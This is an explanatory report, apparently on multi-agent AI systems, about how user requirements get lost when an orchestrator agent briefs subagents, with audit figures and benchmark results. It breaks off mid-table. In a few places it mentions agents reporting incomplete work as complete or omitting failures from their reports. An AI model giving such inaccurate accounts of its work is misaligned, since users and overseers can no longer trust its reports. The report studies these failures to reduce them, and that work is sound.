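# How requirements get lost when an orchestrator agent delegates to subagents

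## How an orchestrator hands work to subagents

In many AI systems, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a user's request into parts and gives each part to another agent, a subagent, with written instructions. The subagents work separately and send back their findings, which the orchestrator combines into one answer. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work this way, and OpenAI also offers it to developers as a beta setting for models including GPT-6.2 Astra. A subagent usually has little to go on besides its written instructions, so if the orchestrator leaves out a condition the user set, the subagent will meet it only by chance.

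### Agents, contexts and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can draw only on what it learned in training and the text currently in front of it, called its *context*, which has a maximum length. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes a thought about what to do next, chooses an action such as a web search or a file edit, and receives the result, which is added to the context before the next thought. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or finds that it cannot continue.

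The *harness* is the software around the model. It runs the tools, stores the conversation, starts subagents and sets the text each subagent begins with. It can have a large effect on results. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by the software company LangChain in which changing only the harness raised the same model's completion rate on a benchmark from 52.8% to 66.5% of tasks. A requirement is any condition the finished work must meet. The harness affects whether a requirement reaches a subagent because it determines what information the subagent has if the orchestrator passes on nothing.

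Developers delegate mainly to keep contexts short. As a session goes on, search results, logs and abandoned attempts pile up around the few lines that define the task, and the session can become less reliable, according to OpenAI's Codex guide *Subagents*. Moving the noisy work elsewhere leaves the main agent with the requirements, the decisions and the final output. Subagents can also run at the same time, so three independent inquiries take only as long as the slowest one. Developers can also give each subagent its own instructions, a cheaper model, or a restricted set of tools, such as one that lets a reviewer read files but not change them. Delegation uses more computation, since every subagent does its own reading and reasoning.

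A single agent can get some of this benefit without any handoff. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares subagents with a single agent whose context the experimenters cleared every three hours, and which then continued from the code it had already written. With the same starting code and at equal cost, clearing the context helped about as much as using subagents. The result depended on the model, though. On one project, delta, clearing the context closed most of the gap between the single agent and subagents with GPT-6.1 Sol but not with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends a single agent where each step depends directly on the one before.

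### One delegation, from request to answer

For example, a charity might want an agent to compare three suppliers of water pumps, subject to six requirements. The comparison must cover only pumps that run off-grid, give prices in euros including delivery, rely on sources from 2026, apply the same test criteria to all three suppliers, and be at most two pages long. Nobody may contact the suppliers.

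The *original request* is everything the charity has asked for, including conditions from earlier in the conversation or from standing instructions. Suppose that the ban on contact came several messages before the rest. The orchestrator splits the request into one part per supplier and writes a *brief* for each subagent, which in practice is text in a tool call. Anthropic tells developers that in Claude Code this text is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so file paths, error messages and decisions belong in it. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, @-mentioning a subagent guarantees that it runs, but the user's message still goes to the orchestrator, which writes the brief.

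Each subagent then works through its own loop of searching and reading. When it stops, it sends back a *report*. The orchestrator normally receives only this report, not the steps behind it, so a subagent can convert a dollar price to euros at an old exchange rate and report only the result. Some reports come from unfinished runs. Claude Code marks a report as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit. Before version 2.1.211, its main agent sometimes reported results for a background subagent that was still working.

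Finally, the orchestrator *merges* the three reports into one comparison and answers the charity. OpenAI gives Codex users a similar sample request, which asks for a review of a code change on six points, with one agent per point. Codex waits for all the results and then returns one consolidated response. The wording can change again at this stage, because the main agent may summarize a report in its reply. Anthropic advises developers who want a subagent's text verbatim to say so in the main agent's prompt.

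A *handoff* is any transfer of work or information between agents, in either direction. Using one subagent therefore involves at least two handoffs, because the orchestrator sends a brief and the subagent returns a report. Anthropic and OpenAI both let subagents start their own subagents, and each added level brings another brief and another report. The orchestrator has further chances to correct mistakes, because both companies' systems let it message a running subagent or give a finished one more work.

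### What a subagent can see

Zhu and colleagues describe the interface between orchestrator and subagent as essentially a prompt. It has no typed contract with a fixed set of fields that software could check for completeness. Whether the subagent gets the right task depends on how well the orchestrator writes.

Harnesses differ in what they give a subagent besides the brief. An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with its own system prompt (the text that defines its role), the brief, any skills (packaged instructions) named in its definition, a snapshot of the project's version history, and the CLAUDE.md files, where users keep standing instructions. It does not have the user's conversation or the files that the main agent has already read, though it can open files in the shared workspace if it knows to look for them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents,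 instead reports that Claude Code passes the parent's system prompt to the child verbatim. The two accounts may describe different versions or different kinds of subagent. In either case, the system prompt does not replace the user's messages.

Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, do not load CLAUDE.md, which keeps research fast and cheap. If the charity had stored its rule about 2026 sources there, a general-purpose subagent would load the rule and an Explore subagent would not. Anthropic reasons that most rules need not reach the subagent, because the main agent has the standing instructions in its own context when it reads the results, and that a user should restate the rules that must. This works for a condition the main agent can apply afterwards, such as discarding a source from 2023, but it would not work for the ban on contacting suppliers, because the main agent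 cannot take back an email. Explore and Plan cannot edit files, but that limit on their tools does not replace the rule.

Some designs isolate the subagent further. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the parent writes a script that launches all the subagents at once, each in a separate workspace, without access to the parent's context or to one another. They write their results to a shared output file, which the parent reads at the end. Other designs give the subagent some or all of the parent's context. A *fork* in Claude Code is a subagent that copies the conversation so far instead of starting fresh, and OpenAI's system has a `fork_turns` parameter that lets the orchestrator decide how much of its context to pass on. A full copy lets the subagent read the user's own words, but it gives up the short context that was a reason for delegating.

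Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five that start subagents explicitly, each by a different mechanism. Codex CLI gives the model tools for starting, messaging, resuming and closing subagents, and lets the model decide when to use them. OpenCode has the model pick from fixed roles, whose permissions the harness enforces. OpenHands routes delegation through the event log that records every other action, which makes the handoff easy to inspect later. Cline offers two simple tools for starting subagents. Gemini CLI gives each subagent a deadline and, when time runs out, one last turn to produce some output.

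A sixth system, Prometheus, by contrast, delegates through nested program stages. At one stage, its code copies the title, body and comments of a reported software issue into named fields for the next. No model rewords the request at that step, so the user's text arrives unchanged. This method suits tasks whose fields a programmer could foresee, which are unlikely to include a charity's conditions for buying pumps. Rombaut ran no performance tests, so the study shows how the designs differ but not which loses the fewest requirements.

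An orchestrator can deliberately supply a lot of context to its subagents. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that translated a theorem from quantum physics and its proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. For each task, the orchestrator sets the subagent's role, its instructions and background notes, the files it may edit, the files it should read, and the class of model it runs on. The subagent can't see the orchestrator's conversation, so the notes partly replace shared memory. They can include a style guide, a list of statements known to be false with their counterexamples, or a memo from a cheaper agent that has searched the existing library for useful results. The orchestrator typically launches three to five subagents at once and gives them separate files to edit, because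 reconciling conflicting edits takes a lot of work. This separation is a convention that nothing enforces. The charity's orchestrator could use the same method by writing the test criteria into one file and attaching it to all three briefs.

### Where each requirement applies

The six requirements do not all belong in the same place.

| Requirement | Where it applies | What the orchestrator has to do |
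|---|---|---|
| Only pumps that run off-grid | Each subagent | Put it in every brief |
| Prices in euros, including delivery | Each subagent | Put it in every brief |
| Sources from 2026 | Each subagent | Put it in every brief |
| No contact with suppliers | Each subagent | Put it in every brief, before any work starts |
| Identical test criteria for all three | Between subagents | Choose the criteria first, then copy the same list into every brief |
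| At most two pages | The merged result only | Apply it at the merge |

Copying the charity's message into every brief would handle the first four requirements but mishandle the others. A subagent told to "use identical test criteria" cannot match its criteria to those of the other two subagents, because it cannot see their work. One may compare pumps by flow rate and warranty, and another by litres per day and the price of spare parts, even though each followed its brief as far as it could. Only the orchestrator can meet this requirement, and it has to do so before the work begins.

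The page limit causes problems if the orchestrator passes it on unchanged. Three subagents that each write two pages produce six in total, and one of them may have cut the delivery costs to make room. The orchestrator can instead apply the limit only when it merges the reports, or give each subagent a shorter one. It also needs to check the four requirements that apply to each subagent during the merge, because it can easily drop the words "including delivery" from a column headed "price".

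### Where a requirement can drop out

On the way from the charity's request to the final comparison, a requirement can disappear at any of these points:

1. The user never states the condition and the orchestrator does not ask, or the condition falls out when the harness condenses a long conversation.
2. The orchestrator splits the job by supplier and assigns the shared test criteria to nobody.
3. The orchestrator writes a brief that leaves out the ban on contact.
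4. The orchestrator rewords a condition, so that "sources from 2026" becomes "recent sources".
5. The ban on contact reaches the subagent as a piece of background, and the subagent does not treat it as binding.
6. The subagent finds a gap in its brief and fills it with a guess, for instance that prices exclude delivery.
7. The subagent fails to meet a condition and does not mention this in its report.
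8. The orchestrator merges the reports without going back to the original request, and tells the charity that the comparison is complete.

Condensing, which developers call compaction, can happen to both the orchestrator's context and the subagent's. When a conversation nears the maximum length, the harness replaces older exchanges with a summary. Zhu and colleagues point out that a summary can drop a condition from early in the session without warning, that later reasoning then relies on the incomplete summary, and that the agent cannot recover the condition once the original text is gone. Claude Code and OpenAI's system both compact subagents' contexts, so a subagent on a long task may lose part of a brief that was complete when it arrived.

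A check on merged work finds only the kinds of error it tests for. In the tensor-network project, the orchestrator combined its subagents' work and confirmed that the whole library still compiled. Early on, the agents had proved the theorem under an extra assumption that holds only for a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct for the narrower statement. A human noticed that this was not the intended theorem only by reading a plain-language outline of the project, and by then many later results depended on the assumption. Lu and colleagues held six such reviews and found 10 to 30 issues in each, mostly missing hypotheses, mismatched definitions and overly general claims.

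If a pump that needs mains power turns up in the charity's comparison, a reader cannot tell why from the final text alone, but can from the *trace*, the recorded sequence of messages and actions. If the charity never mentioned off-grid use and the orchestrator never found out, the failure is an *elicitation gap*, meaning that the orchestrator did not obtain the requirement from the user. If the condition is in the conversation but in none of the briefs, the failure is a *handoff loss*. If the condition was in the subagent's brief and the subagent included the pump anyway, the failure is an *implementation error*. A better brief fixes only the handoff loss. One audit of a benchmark has measured the three causes separately, while general taxonomies of agent failure divide failures differently. The scheme fits best where a subagent has to act on the requirement. If the answer to the charity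 ran to six pages, it would break a length limit that no brief contained, but the place to look for the fault would still be the merge.

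## Requirements the brief leaves out

The simplest kind of handoff loss is omission, where the orchestrator leaves a condition out of its briefs. In the pump example, a subagent that was never told about the ban on contacting suppliers may well email one to ask for a price, as many people would.

### How a condition drops out

One cause is paraphrase. Instead of forwarding the user's message, an orchestrator often describes one part of the job in new words and keeps only what seems to define that part. "Find out what supplier A's off-grid pumps cost" fairly describes a third of the charity's job, but it doesn't mention euros, delivery, the age of the sources or the ban on contact. Paraphrasing can also add details. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that models put unsupported details into the search queries they delegated. Omissions are harder to spot than additions because they don't leave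 an incorrect sentence in the brief.

An orchestrator can also mistake a condition for background. The charity's ban on contact came several messages before the rest of the request, so an orchestrator that writes its briefs mainly from the latest message may treat the ban as context rather than as an instruction to pass on to a subagent.

A condition can also be left out because the orchestrator or the user assumes that the subagent already has it. The assumption is easy to make because it is partly true. An ordinary Claude Code subagent loads the user's CLAUDE.md files. But Anthropic says that, unless it is a fork, it does not follow the user's output style, a setting that shapes how the main agent writes, or load auto memory, the notes that Claude keeps for later sessions. If the charity had asked for euros last month and Claude had saved that preference in auto memory, the main agent would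 have it but the three subagents would not. Developers can also switch off most CLAUDE.md files for a custom subagent with a setting called `omitClaudeMd`, which Anthropic recommends for subagents that get everything they need from the brief. With that setting on, the brief has to repeat any condition that those files contain.

Telling the orchestrator to copy everything word for word does not reliably prevent omissions. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on StuLife, a benchmark of 1,284 consecutive tasks from a simulated year at college. One run takes thousands of model calls, far more than fit in one context, so each agent hands the remaining work to a fresh subagent when its context fills up. In one set-up, each agent had to write out the user's prompt again for its successor, and the prompt told it to copy the text verbatim. After several handoffs, two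 instructions had disappeared or badly degraded: one to search the lecture material before answering exam questions, and one to keep a record of the agent's own earlier steps. In nearly every run, the agents eventually stopped keeping the record.

Li and colleagues also built a version in which the prompt and the full history were variables in a program, so that an agent could pass them on without retyping them. It passed 72.5% of the tasks that depended on information from more than 50 tasks earlier, compared with 38.5% for the version that copied by hand. Careless copying explains only part of the difference, because the variables also preserved history that agents in the other version had to record themselves. The experiment used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and a larger one might copy better. But it shows that an explicit instruction to copy can fail, and that the instruction itself can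 get lost as agents pass it on.

### Conditions that no single part owns

Requirements that apply to every subtask are easier to omit unnoticed than those that define a single subtask. When the orchestrator splits the charity's job by supplier, each brief covers one supplier. If it forgot supplier B, the comparison would have no column for B, and anyone could see the gap. The orchestrator must also tell all three subagents not to contact the suppliers, but each brief would seem complete without that instruction, and the comparison would not reveal the omission.

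Software engineers call this sort of requirement a *crosscutting concern*, which is one that applies throughout a program and belongs to no single module, such as security or error logging. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and uses two older terms for the problems it causes. *Scattering* means one concern ends up in many modules, and *tangling* means one module has to deal with many concerns. A single step such as calling a language model provider involves security, cost, reliability and observability (how easily people can see what the system is doing). The paper argues that agent systems have more of this overlap than traditional software. Delegation produces both problems. The ban on contact is scattered over three briefs, and each brief mixes one supplier's details with four general conditions.

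Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe such losses mathematically. They study chains of agents in which each agent works in its own context and passes a short message to the next. Let M be everything in the first agent's context, m the message it sends, X what the next agent has anyway (its own instructions and its first view of the environment), and Y the result that the next agent should produce. The information lost in the message is then

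Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

where I(M; Y | X) measures how much M reveals about Y to someone who already has X, and I(m; Y | X) does the same for the message. The sender makes m out of M, so m cannot reveal more about Y than M does, and Δ is never negative. A brief works in the same way, with the orchestrator's context as M. The formula also shows when an omission is harmless. If the subagent loads a file that states the rule, the rule is already part of X, and leaving it out of the brief loses nothing.

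Shortening the context has a benefit too, which Yu and colleagues write as H(M | m), the amount of earlier context that the message strips away. The net gain from passing a message instead of the whole context is

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ

where β is a weight that they take to rise with the ability of the model that receives the message. A strong model can find what it needs in a long, cluttered context, so it gains less from a short message and suffers more when something is missing. The 18 comparisons they ran, on five benchmarks with three models, fit this pattern. Splitting the work helped when the messages kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models, and the benefit shrank or turned into a loss when they did not.

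Another of their results applies directly to crosscutting conditions. A message can give the next agent everything it needs and still leave out something that a later agent needs. Suppose the orchestrator asks a subagent to list each supplier's pump models, and that subagent starts another to look up the prices. The phrase "including delivery" doesn't affect the list of models, so the first subagent can do its own job without it and may not pass it on to the second, the only one that has to act on it.

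### The AppSci-Bench handoff audit

These arguments explain how a brief can lose a condition, but not how often it happens. The most direct count comes from *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026), which tests whether a language model can build an AI agent for a business. Its seven tasks include checking contracts against company policy and turning customer calls into structured records. The model interviews a simulated business user, who reveals details only when asked, and then builds, tests and submits a program. The benchmark runs that program on cases the model has not seen.

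In AppSciAgent, the harness that Srivastava and colleagues wrote for the benchmark, the orchestrator talks to the business user and a coding subagent does the programming. The orchestrator delegates through a tool call with two free-text arguments, `task` and `context`. Each call starts a new conversation, but files in the workspace remain. The harness's advice on these arguments is sound but general. Under it, the orchestrator should provide clear, specific task descriptions and relevant context, while the subagent handles implementation details. The advice doesn't include copying technical names exactly.

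The orchestrator's system prompt explains that attached files arrive as objects with three fields, `file_type`, `file_name` and `file_data`. The last one holds the file's contents in base64, a way of writing any file as plain text. A program that looks for the contents under another name can't read its input. Srivastava and colleagues chose this detail because it is easy to check whether a brief contains a field name. The orchestrators also had to pass on business rules, the user's answers and test conditions, but deciding whether a brief conveys a business rule takes judgement.

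In one build of the contract-checking task, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed, sensibly but wrongly, that the text would be in a field called `content`, `data` or `b64`, so the program never read the contracts. It scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build, the orchestrator told the subagent to base64-decode the "file data", and the program scored 0.50.

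The audit covers all 292 AppSciAgent builds that contained code, from seven models, and makes two checks:

- *Attachments.* Three tasks attach files to each case. A build fails if its code never mentions `file_data`.
- *Response fields.* Three tasks, two of which also attach files, require answers in a fixed format. A build fails if the benchmark rejects at least half of its answers for breaking that format.

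Srivastava and colleagues then classed each failure as a handoff loss if the field name had reached the orchestrator but not the subagent, an elicitation gap if it had never reached the orchestrator, or an implementation error if it had reached the subagent.

| Builds | Handoff losses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks | 29 of 292 | 9.9% |
| The three tasks with attachments | 29 of 126 | 23.0% |
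| Compliance review (checking contracts) | 24 of 42 | 57.1% |
| Slides | 4 of 42 | 9.5% |
| Customer calls | 1 of 42 | 2.4% |
| The other four tasks | 0 of 166 | 0% |

All 29 losses concern the attachment field. The 23% figure is more informative than the 9.9% figure, which also covers four tasks that had no attachment field to lose. Handoff losses make up 29 of the 54 contract failures in the audit, where a "contract" is the agreed format for input and output.

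The response fields failed for other reasons. Of those 25 failures, 19 were elicitation gaps, which a perfect brief would not have prevented, and 6 were implementation errors. The attachment format and the response fields failed differently partly because the orchestrator had to get them from different places. The attachment format was in its system prompt from the start, but it had to ask the business user for the response fields, and often it did not. Even Claude Opus 5, the model that did best at this, obtained only 65% of the requirements on the benchmark's checklist, compared with 83% for the human participants.

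Srivastava and colleagues suggest that compliance review did so badly because its specification has no section on the interface, so the orchestrator had the name `file_data` only in its general instructions. The specification for the customer-call task, by contrast, says to decode `file_data` to read the transcript. The orchestrator seems to have treated the requirement as background, though three tasks are too few to rule out some other difference between them.

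Compliance builds where the name was lost in the handoff scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The missing name doesn't explain all of that difference, because weaker models lost it more often and would probably have scored lower anyway.

### Which models lost the field name

Each model made 18 builds on the three attachment tasks, six per task. The two Opus models also ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. These are their makers' own coding tools, or "native" harnesses.

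| Model | Handoff losses in AppSciAgent | Attachment failures in native harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 | not run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 | not run |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 | not run |

On compliance review, the three weakest models lost the name in at least 16 of their 18 builds. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lost nothing, so all 24 losses on that task belong to the other five models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had four losses each, so they account for at most eight of the 24, which leaves at least 16 for the three weakest. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that strong models are largely immune and that even weaker models lose the name only intermittently, but the second conclusion needs qualifying for this task.

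The claim about strong models also rests on few builds. If a model loses the name with probability p in each build, the chance of no losses in 18 independent builds is (1 − p)^18. That chance is about 5% when p is 15%, so zero losses in 18 builds is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 15% (the one-sided 95% bound). Nearly all the losses occurred in compliance review, so the six builds on that task are the harder test, and zero losses in six only rules out rates above about 39%. Opus 5 clearly did better than the weakest models, but the audit does not show that it would always keep the name.

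This fits with Yu and colleagues' finding that missing information harms the performance of stronger models more. Srivastava and colleagues counted how often a model leaves something out when it writes a brief, while Yu and colleagues examined how an omission affects the model that reads the message. A strong orchestrator may omit less, but each omission may still reduce a strong subagent's performance more.

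All 54 native builds read their attachments, but the native harnesses differed from AppSciAgent in that the agent that wrote the code also read the interface itself, and in that it read the interface from a file, `context.json`. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of avoiding the handoff from the benefit of having the file. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give AppSciAgent's subagent the specification as a file too, which would help separate the two. The native harnesses did not eliminate elicitation gaps. Their only contract failures were in two builds of the supplier invoice-checking task, where the agent never asked for the response fields.

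The lost field name also explains only part of the difference in overall scores between harnesses. Opus 5 never lost it, yet when the instructions told it to test and improve its own work, it scored 44.7% in AppSciAgent and 59.1% in Claude Code, which used about twice as many tokens. Without those instructions, it scored higher in AppSciAgent (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%).

### Why the true rate is probably higher

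The audit gives a lower bound on handoff losses, mainly because of how it assigns causes. Srivastava and colleagues searched for the exact field name in the orchestrator's calls to its subagents. If the orchestrator mentioned `file_data` only after the subagent had written the code, they counted the failure as an implementation error, even though the original brief had left out the name.

The audit also starts from failed programs, so it doesn't count briefs that omitted the name if the subagent guessed it correctly or found it in a workspace file. The share of briefs that are incomplete could therefore be well above the share of failures they caused.

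The 23% figure applies to one technical detail in one harness. Nobody has counted how often the requirements that the audit did not check were lost in the same builds. A business rule could be left out of a brief as easily as a field name, or more easily, since a programmer's subagent has an obvious use for a field name. There is therefore no good reason to use 23% as the rate for, say, the charity's ban on contact.

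### How small losses add up

Even a low rate of loss matters when an orchestrator has to make many copies. Four of the charity's six requirements have to reach every subagent, and there are three subagents, so the orchestrator has to get 12 copies across. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each copy has a 97% chance of arriving and that the copies are independent of one another. The chance that all 12 arrive is

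0.97^12 ≈ 0.69

so about three requests in ten would lose at least one copy. With ten subagents there would be 40 copies, and all of them would arrive only about 30% of the time. To get all 12 copies across in 95% of requests, the orchestrator would need to deliver each one 99.6% of the time.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that losses are independent. If every attachment build in the audit had run the same risk, the 29 losses would have come to about ten per task, but they came to 24, 4 and 1. The losses had a common cause, because builds of the same task shared a specification, and where it did not mention the field, orchestrator after orchestrator left the field out.

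Something similar probably happens within a single request. An orchestrator with three similar briefs to write is likely to compose one and then change the supplier's name. If the first brief lacks "including delivery", so do the other two. The same 97% can then produce quite different results, depending on how the losses go together:

| How losses go together | Chance that all 12 copies arrive |
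|---|---|
| No request ever loses more than one copy | 64% |
| Every copy is independent | 69% |
| Each requirement is in all three briefs or in none | 89% |
| All 12 copies arrive or none do | 97% |

Every row averages 0.36 missing copies per request. When losses cluster, fewer requests go wrong, but each one that does is missing more copies. These failures may also be harder to catch. If only one subagent leaves out delivery costs, its price may look oddly low beside the other two, and the orchestrator might notice. If all three leave them out, the prices are consistent and the comparison looks sound.

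Clustering also makes an average rate a poor guide to any particular job. An average of 97% could come from three requirements that always arrive and a fourth that arrives 88% of the time. For a user who cared mostly about the fourth, the average would be too optimistic. The audit compared separate builds rather than several briefs for the same job, so it can't measure how strongly losses within one request are correlated, but it does give good reason to expect that they are not independent.

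### Two accounts from developers

Developers have described omissions that no benchmark has measured. In *Lessons from Building a Deep Research System*, Mehta writes about a system at the company TinyFish that searches the web and produces long, cited reports. The first version had a separate planner, which turned the user's question into sub-questions and search queries for the orchestrator to carry out. As evidence came in, the orchestrator could ask the planner for a revised plan.

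In TinyFish's research system, the orchestrator kept the whole conversation, the earlier reports and the intermediate findings, while the planner started afresh on each call with only a structured summary of the system's state. This caused trouble with follow-up questions. For example, a user might read a report on a company's overall market position and then ask the system to focus only on pricing risks in Southeast Asia. The orchestrator interpreted this limit correctly from the conversation, but the planner frequently widened the research back to the whole market. TinyFish eventually removed the planner and had the orchestrator do the planning.

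When a limit is lost at the planning stage, every later step is affected. Each search can follow its own query and still be part of a study that the user has just ruled out. All the searches miss the same limit because they come from one plan.

Mehta argues that passing more context would not have solved the problem, because the planner would always have had to rebuild an understanding the orchestrator already had. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the summary may have had no place for the one-line requirement "Only pricing risks, only Southeast Asia". Mehta does not report a test in which the planner received the user's latest message word for word, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

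*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a problem with a more definite cause. A subagent does not inherit the skills active in the main session unless the orchestrator passes them along. Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, had started a Claude Code session with skills active, for guidance on coding in one case and on design in another. Garg assumed that any subagents would follow the same guidance, but they did not.

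Garg first considered making the orchestrator stop before starting any subagents, list the skills each one should load, and wait for approval. Garg dropped this plan, expecting to end up approving the lists without reading them. The orchestrator had lacked a fact about how skills work; as far as Garg could tell, it had not been choosing badly. Under the rule Garg kept, the orchestrator must name the skills relevant to each subagent's task and point the subagent to the skill file. It has to ask for approval only before starting an unusually large batch of subagents, or when it is unclear which subagent owns which files.

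According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a subagent receives only the skills its definition lists. The Claude Code documentation says that a subagent can still invoke many unlisted skills, so it may still be able to get the guidance it needs. But it has to realise that it needs the skill, and it has little reason to look for one that the brief does not mention.

TinyFish removed the handoff, while Garg kept it and added a pointer to the brief. Garg's solution works well for something with a name and a file, like a skill. It is less obvious how to point to an understanding built up over a long conversation, which Mehta believed the planner lacked. But removing the handoff gives up the short context that delegation protects, which is the main subject of Garg's article.

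One account can show that a particular failure is possible. The evidence is strongest when the failure follows from a fixed rule in the software, as with Garg's skills, because anyone can check the rule in the documentation and expect the same result every time. The planner's tendency to widen requests depends instead on how a model reads a summary, so it may occur with some models, wordings and topics but not others. Mehta says it happened frequently but gives no count, so a reader cannot tell whether it affected one follow-up in three or nine in ten.

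Neither account measures whether the remedy worked. TinyFish later found that its reports had improved, but by then its developers had also changed how the system ranked sources and weighed evidence. Garg calls the article exploratory and says the rules suited work with Claude Sonnet 5, but has not tested them with other models. TinyFish and Garg also wrote about omissions they had noticed, so their accounts may miss those that are harder to spot. Someone who asked for a report will notice if it covers the wrong region, but may not notice that a supplier's price looks low because it leaves out delivery.

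## Requirements changed when the orchestrator rewords the task

An orchestrator can add a guess of its own to a brief, which then looks complete but describes the wrong task. The charity wants pumps that run off-grid, which could mean solar, wind, diesel or hand pumps. An orchestrator that associates "off-grid" with solar panels might write "List supplier A's solar pumps, with prices in euros including delivery". A subagent could follow that brief exactly and still miss the hand pump that would have suited the charity best. Checking the report against the brief would not reveal the mistake, because the two agree.

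### A test with simple factual questions

The most detailed study of such changes is *Lost in Delegation*, published in November 2026 by Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum. They wanted to know whether answers become more accurate when an orchestrator hands web searches to subagents. Each question asked for several unrelated facts, so it was easy to split. They compared four set-ups:

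- *No tools:* one model answers from memory.
- *Single agent:* one model answers with the help of web search.
- *Forced delegation:* an orchestrator has to send every part of the question to a subagent.
- *Optional delegation:* an orchestrator may answer parts from memory and delegate the rest.

In both delegated set-ups, only the subagents could search, and they sent back only their final answers. The same model was used as orchestrator and subagent. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

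The questions came from four datasets. Each question asked for the release years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prizes, the economic growth of four countries in a given year, or the launch years of four products that had won a design award. Each dataset had one version covering facts from 2021 or earlier, which the models could have learned in training, and another covering 2025 and 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data end).

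For a question about five books, the single agent could make ten searches and open 15 pages, divided among the books as it liked. An orchestrator could call a subagent ten times, and each call allowed two searches and three pages. Delegation therefore allowed up to twice as many searches in total, but a subagent researching a difficult book had to stop after two.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

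The table shows the share of facts each set-up got right, averaged over the four models and four datasets.

| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Before the cutoff, forced delegation was about as accurate as a single agent, so splitting the work between contexts did little harm when the orchestrator was likely to know the subject. After the cutoff, the single agent did almost as well as before, but accuracy fell by about ten percentage points with both forms of delegation.

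Four models, four datasets and two periods give 32 comparisons between each form of delegation and the single agent. Optional delegation was worse in 22, better in 7 and tied in 3. Forced delegation was worse in 21, better in 10 and tied in 1. If delegation made no difference and each untied comparison were a coin toss, optional delegation would do this badly or worse about 0.4% of the time, and forced delegation about 3.5% of the time. The real chances are probably higher, because the comparisons share models and questions and so are not independent. The evidence against optional delegation is still stronger than the evidence against forced delegation.

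Accuracy was somewhat lower when delegation was optional because the orchestrators answered 21% of the items from memory. For example, GPT-OSS named the wrong author for the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* and gave its release year as 2021 instead of 2018. It got the year right when it had to delegate the question.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model and questions | Single agent | Optional delegation | Forced delegation |
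|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, economic growth, after cutoff | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, books, after cutoff | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS, books, after cutoff | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Claude, economic growth, after cutoff | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Claude, products, before cutoff | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, Nobel laureates, before cutoff | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Delegation helped Claude on economic growth in both periods and on the older products. Qwen did better with forced delegation than alone in six of its eight conditions, by as much as 25 points on the newer products. Qwen was often the weakest of the four as a single agent, so its gains fit Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that weaker models benefit more from a short context. GPT-5 was the strongest single agent and lost the most from delegation.

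Some of these scores rest on few separate facts. For instance, the 120 newer product questions draw on only 20 products, so one obscure product affects about six questions. Stojanovska and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the questions were independent, which probably makes the margins too narrow.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

*The Night We Met* is both a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and a song by the band Lord Huron. When GPT-5 received the title in a list, it told its subagent to find the song's release year. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song, but the user meant the novel. Telling the subagent to search harder or check its sources would not have helped, because it had already answered the question GPT-5 gave it.

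Another task involved *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5 asked its subagent for the most notable film or short film with exactly that title. The subagent's searches turned up evidence of the novel three times. It still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 put that year in the final answer.

To see how common such changes were, Stojanovska and colleagues had a language model compare the orchestrator's first brief about each book with the user's question and copy out any words in the brief that narrowed or changed which work was meant. For the single agent, they used its first search query about the book. Orchestrators added more details to their briefs than single agents added to their searches. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 named the type of work, such as "novel", in up to 98% of its briefs about older books.

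The next table shows how often a model was right when it added the type of work. The first figure in each cell is for books published before the cutoff, and the second is for books published after it.

| Model | Single agent | Optional delegation | Forced delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% → 63% | 76% → 4% | 93% → 6% |
| GPT-OSS | 58% → 28% | 51% → 16% | 58% → 21% |
| Qwen | 82% → none added | 81% → 53% | 69% → 22% |
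| Claude | 99% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

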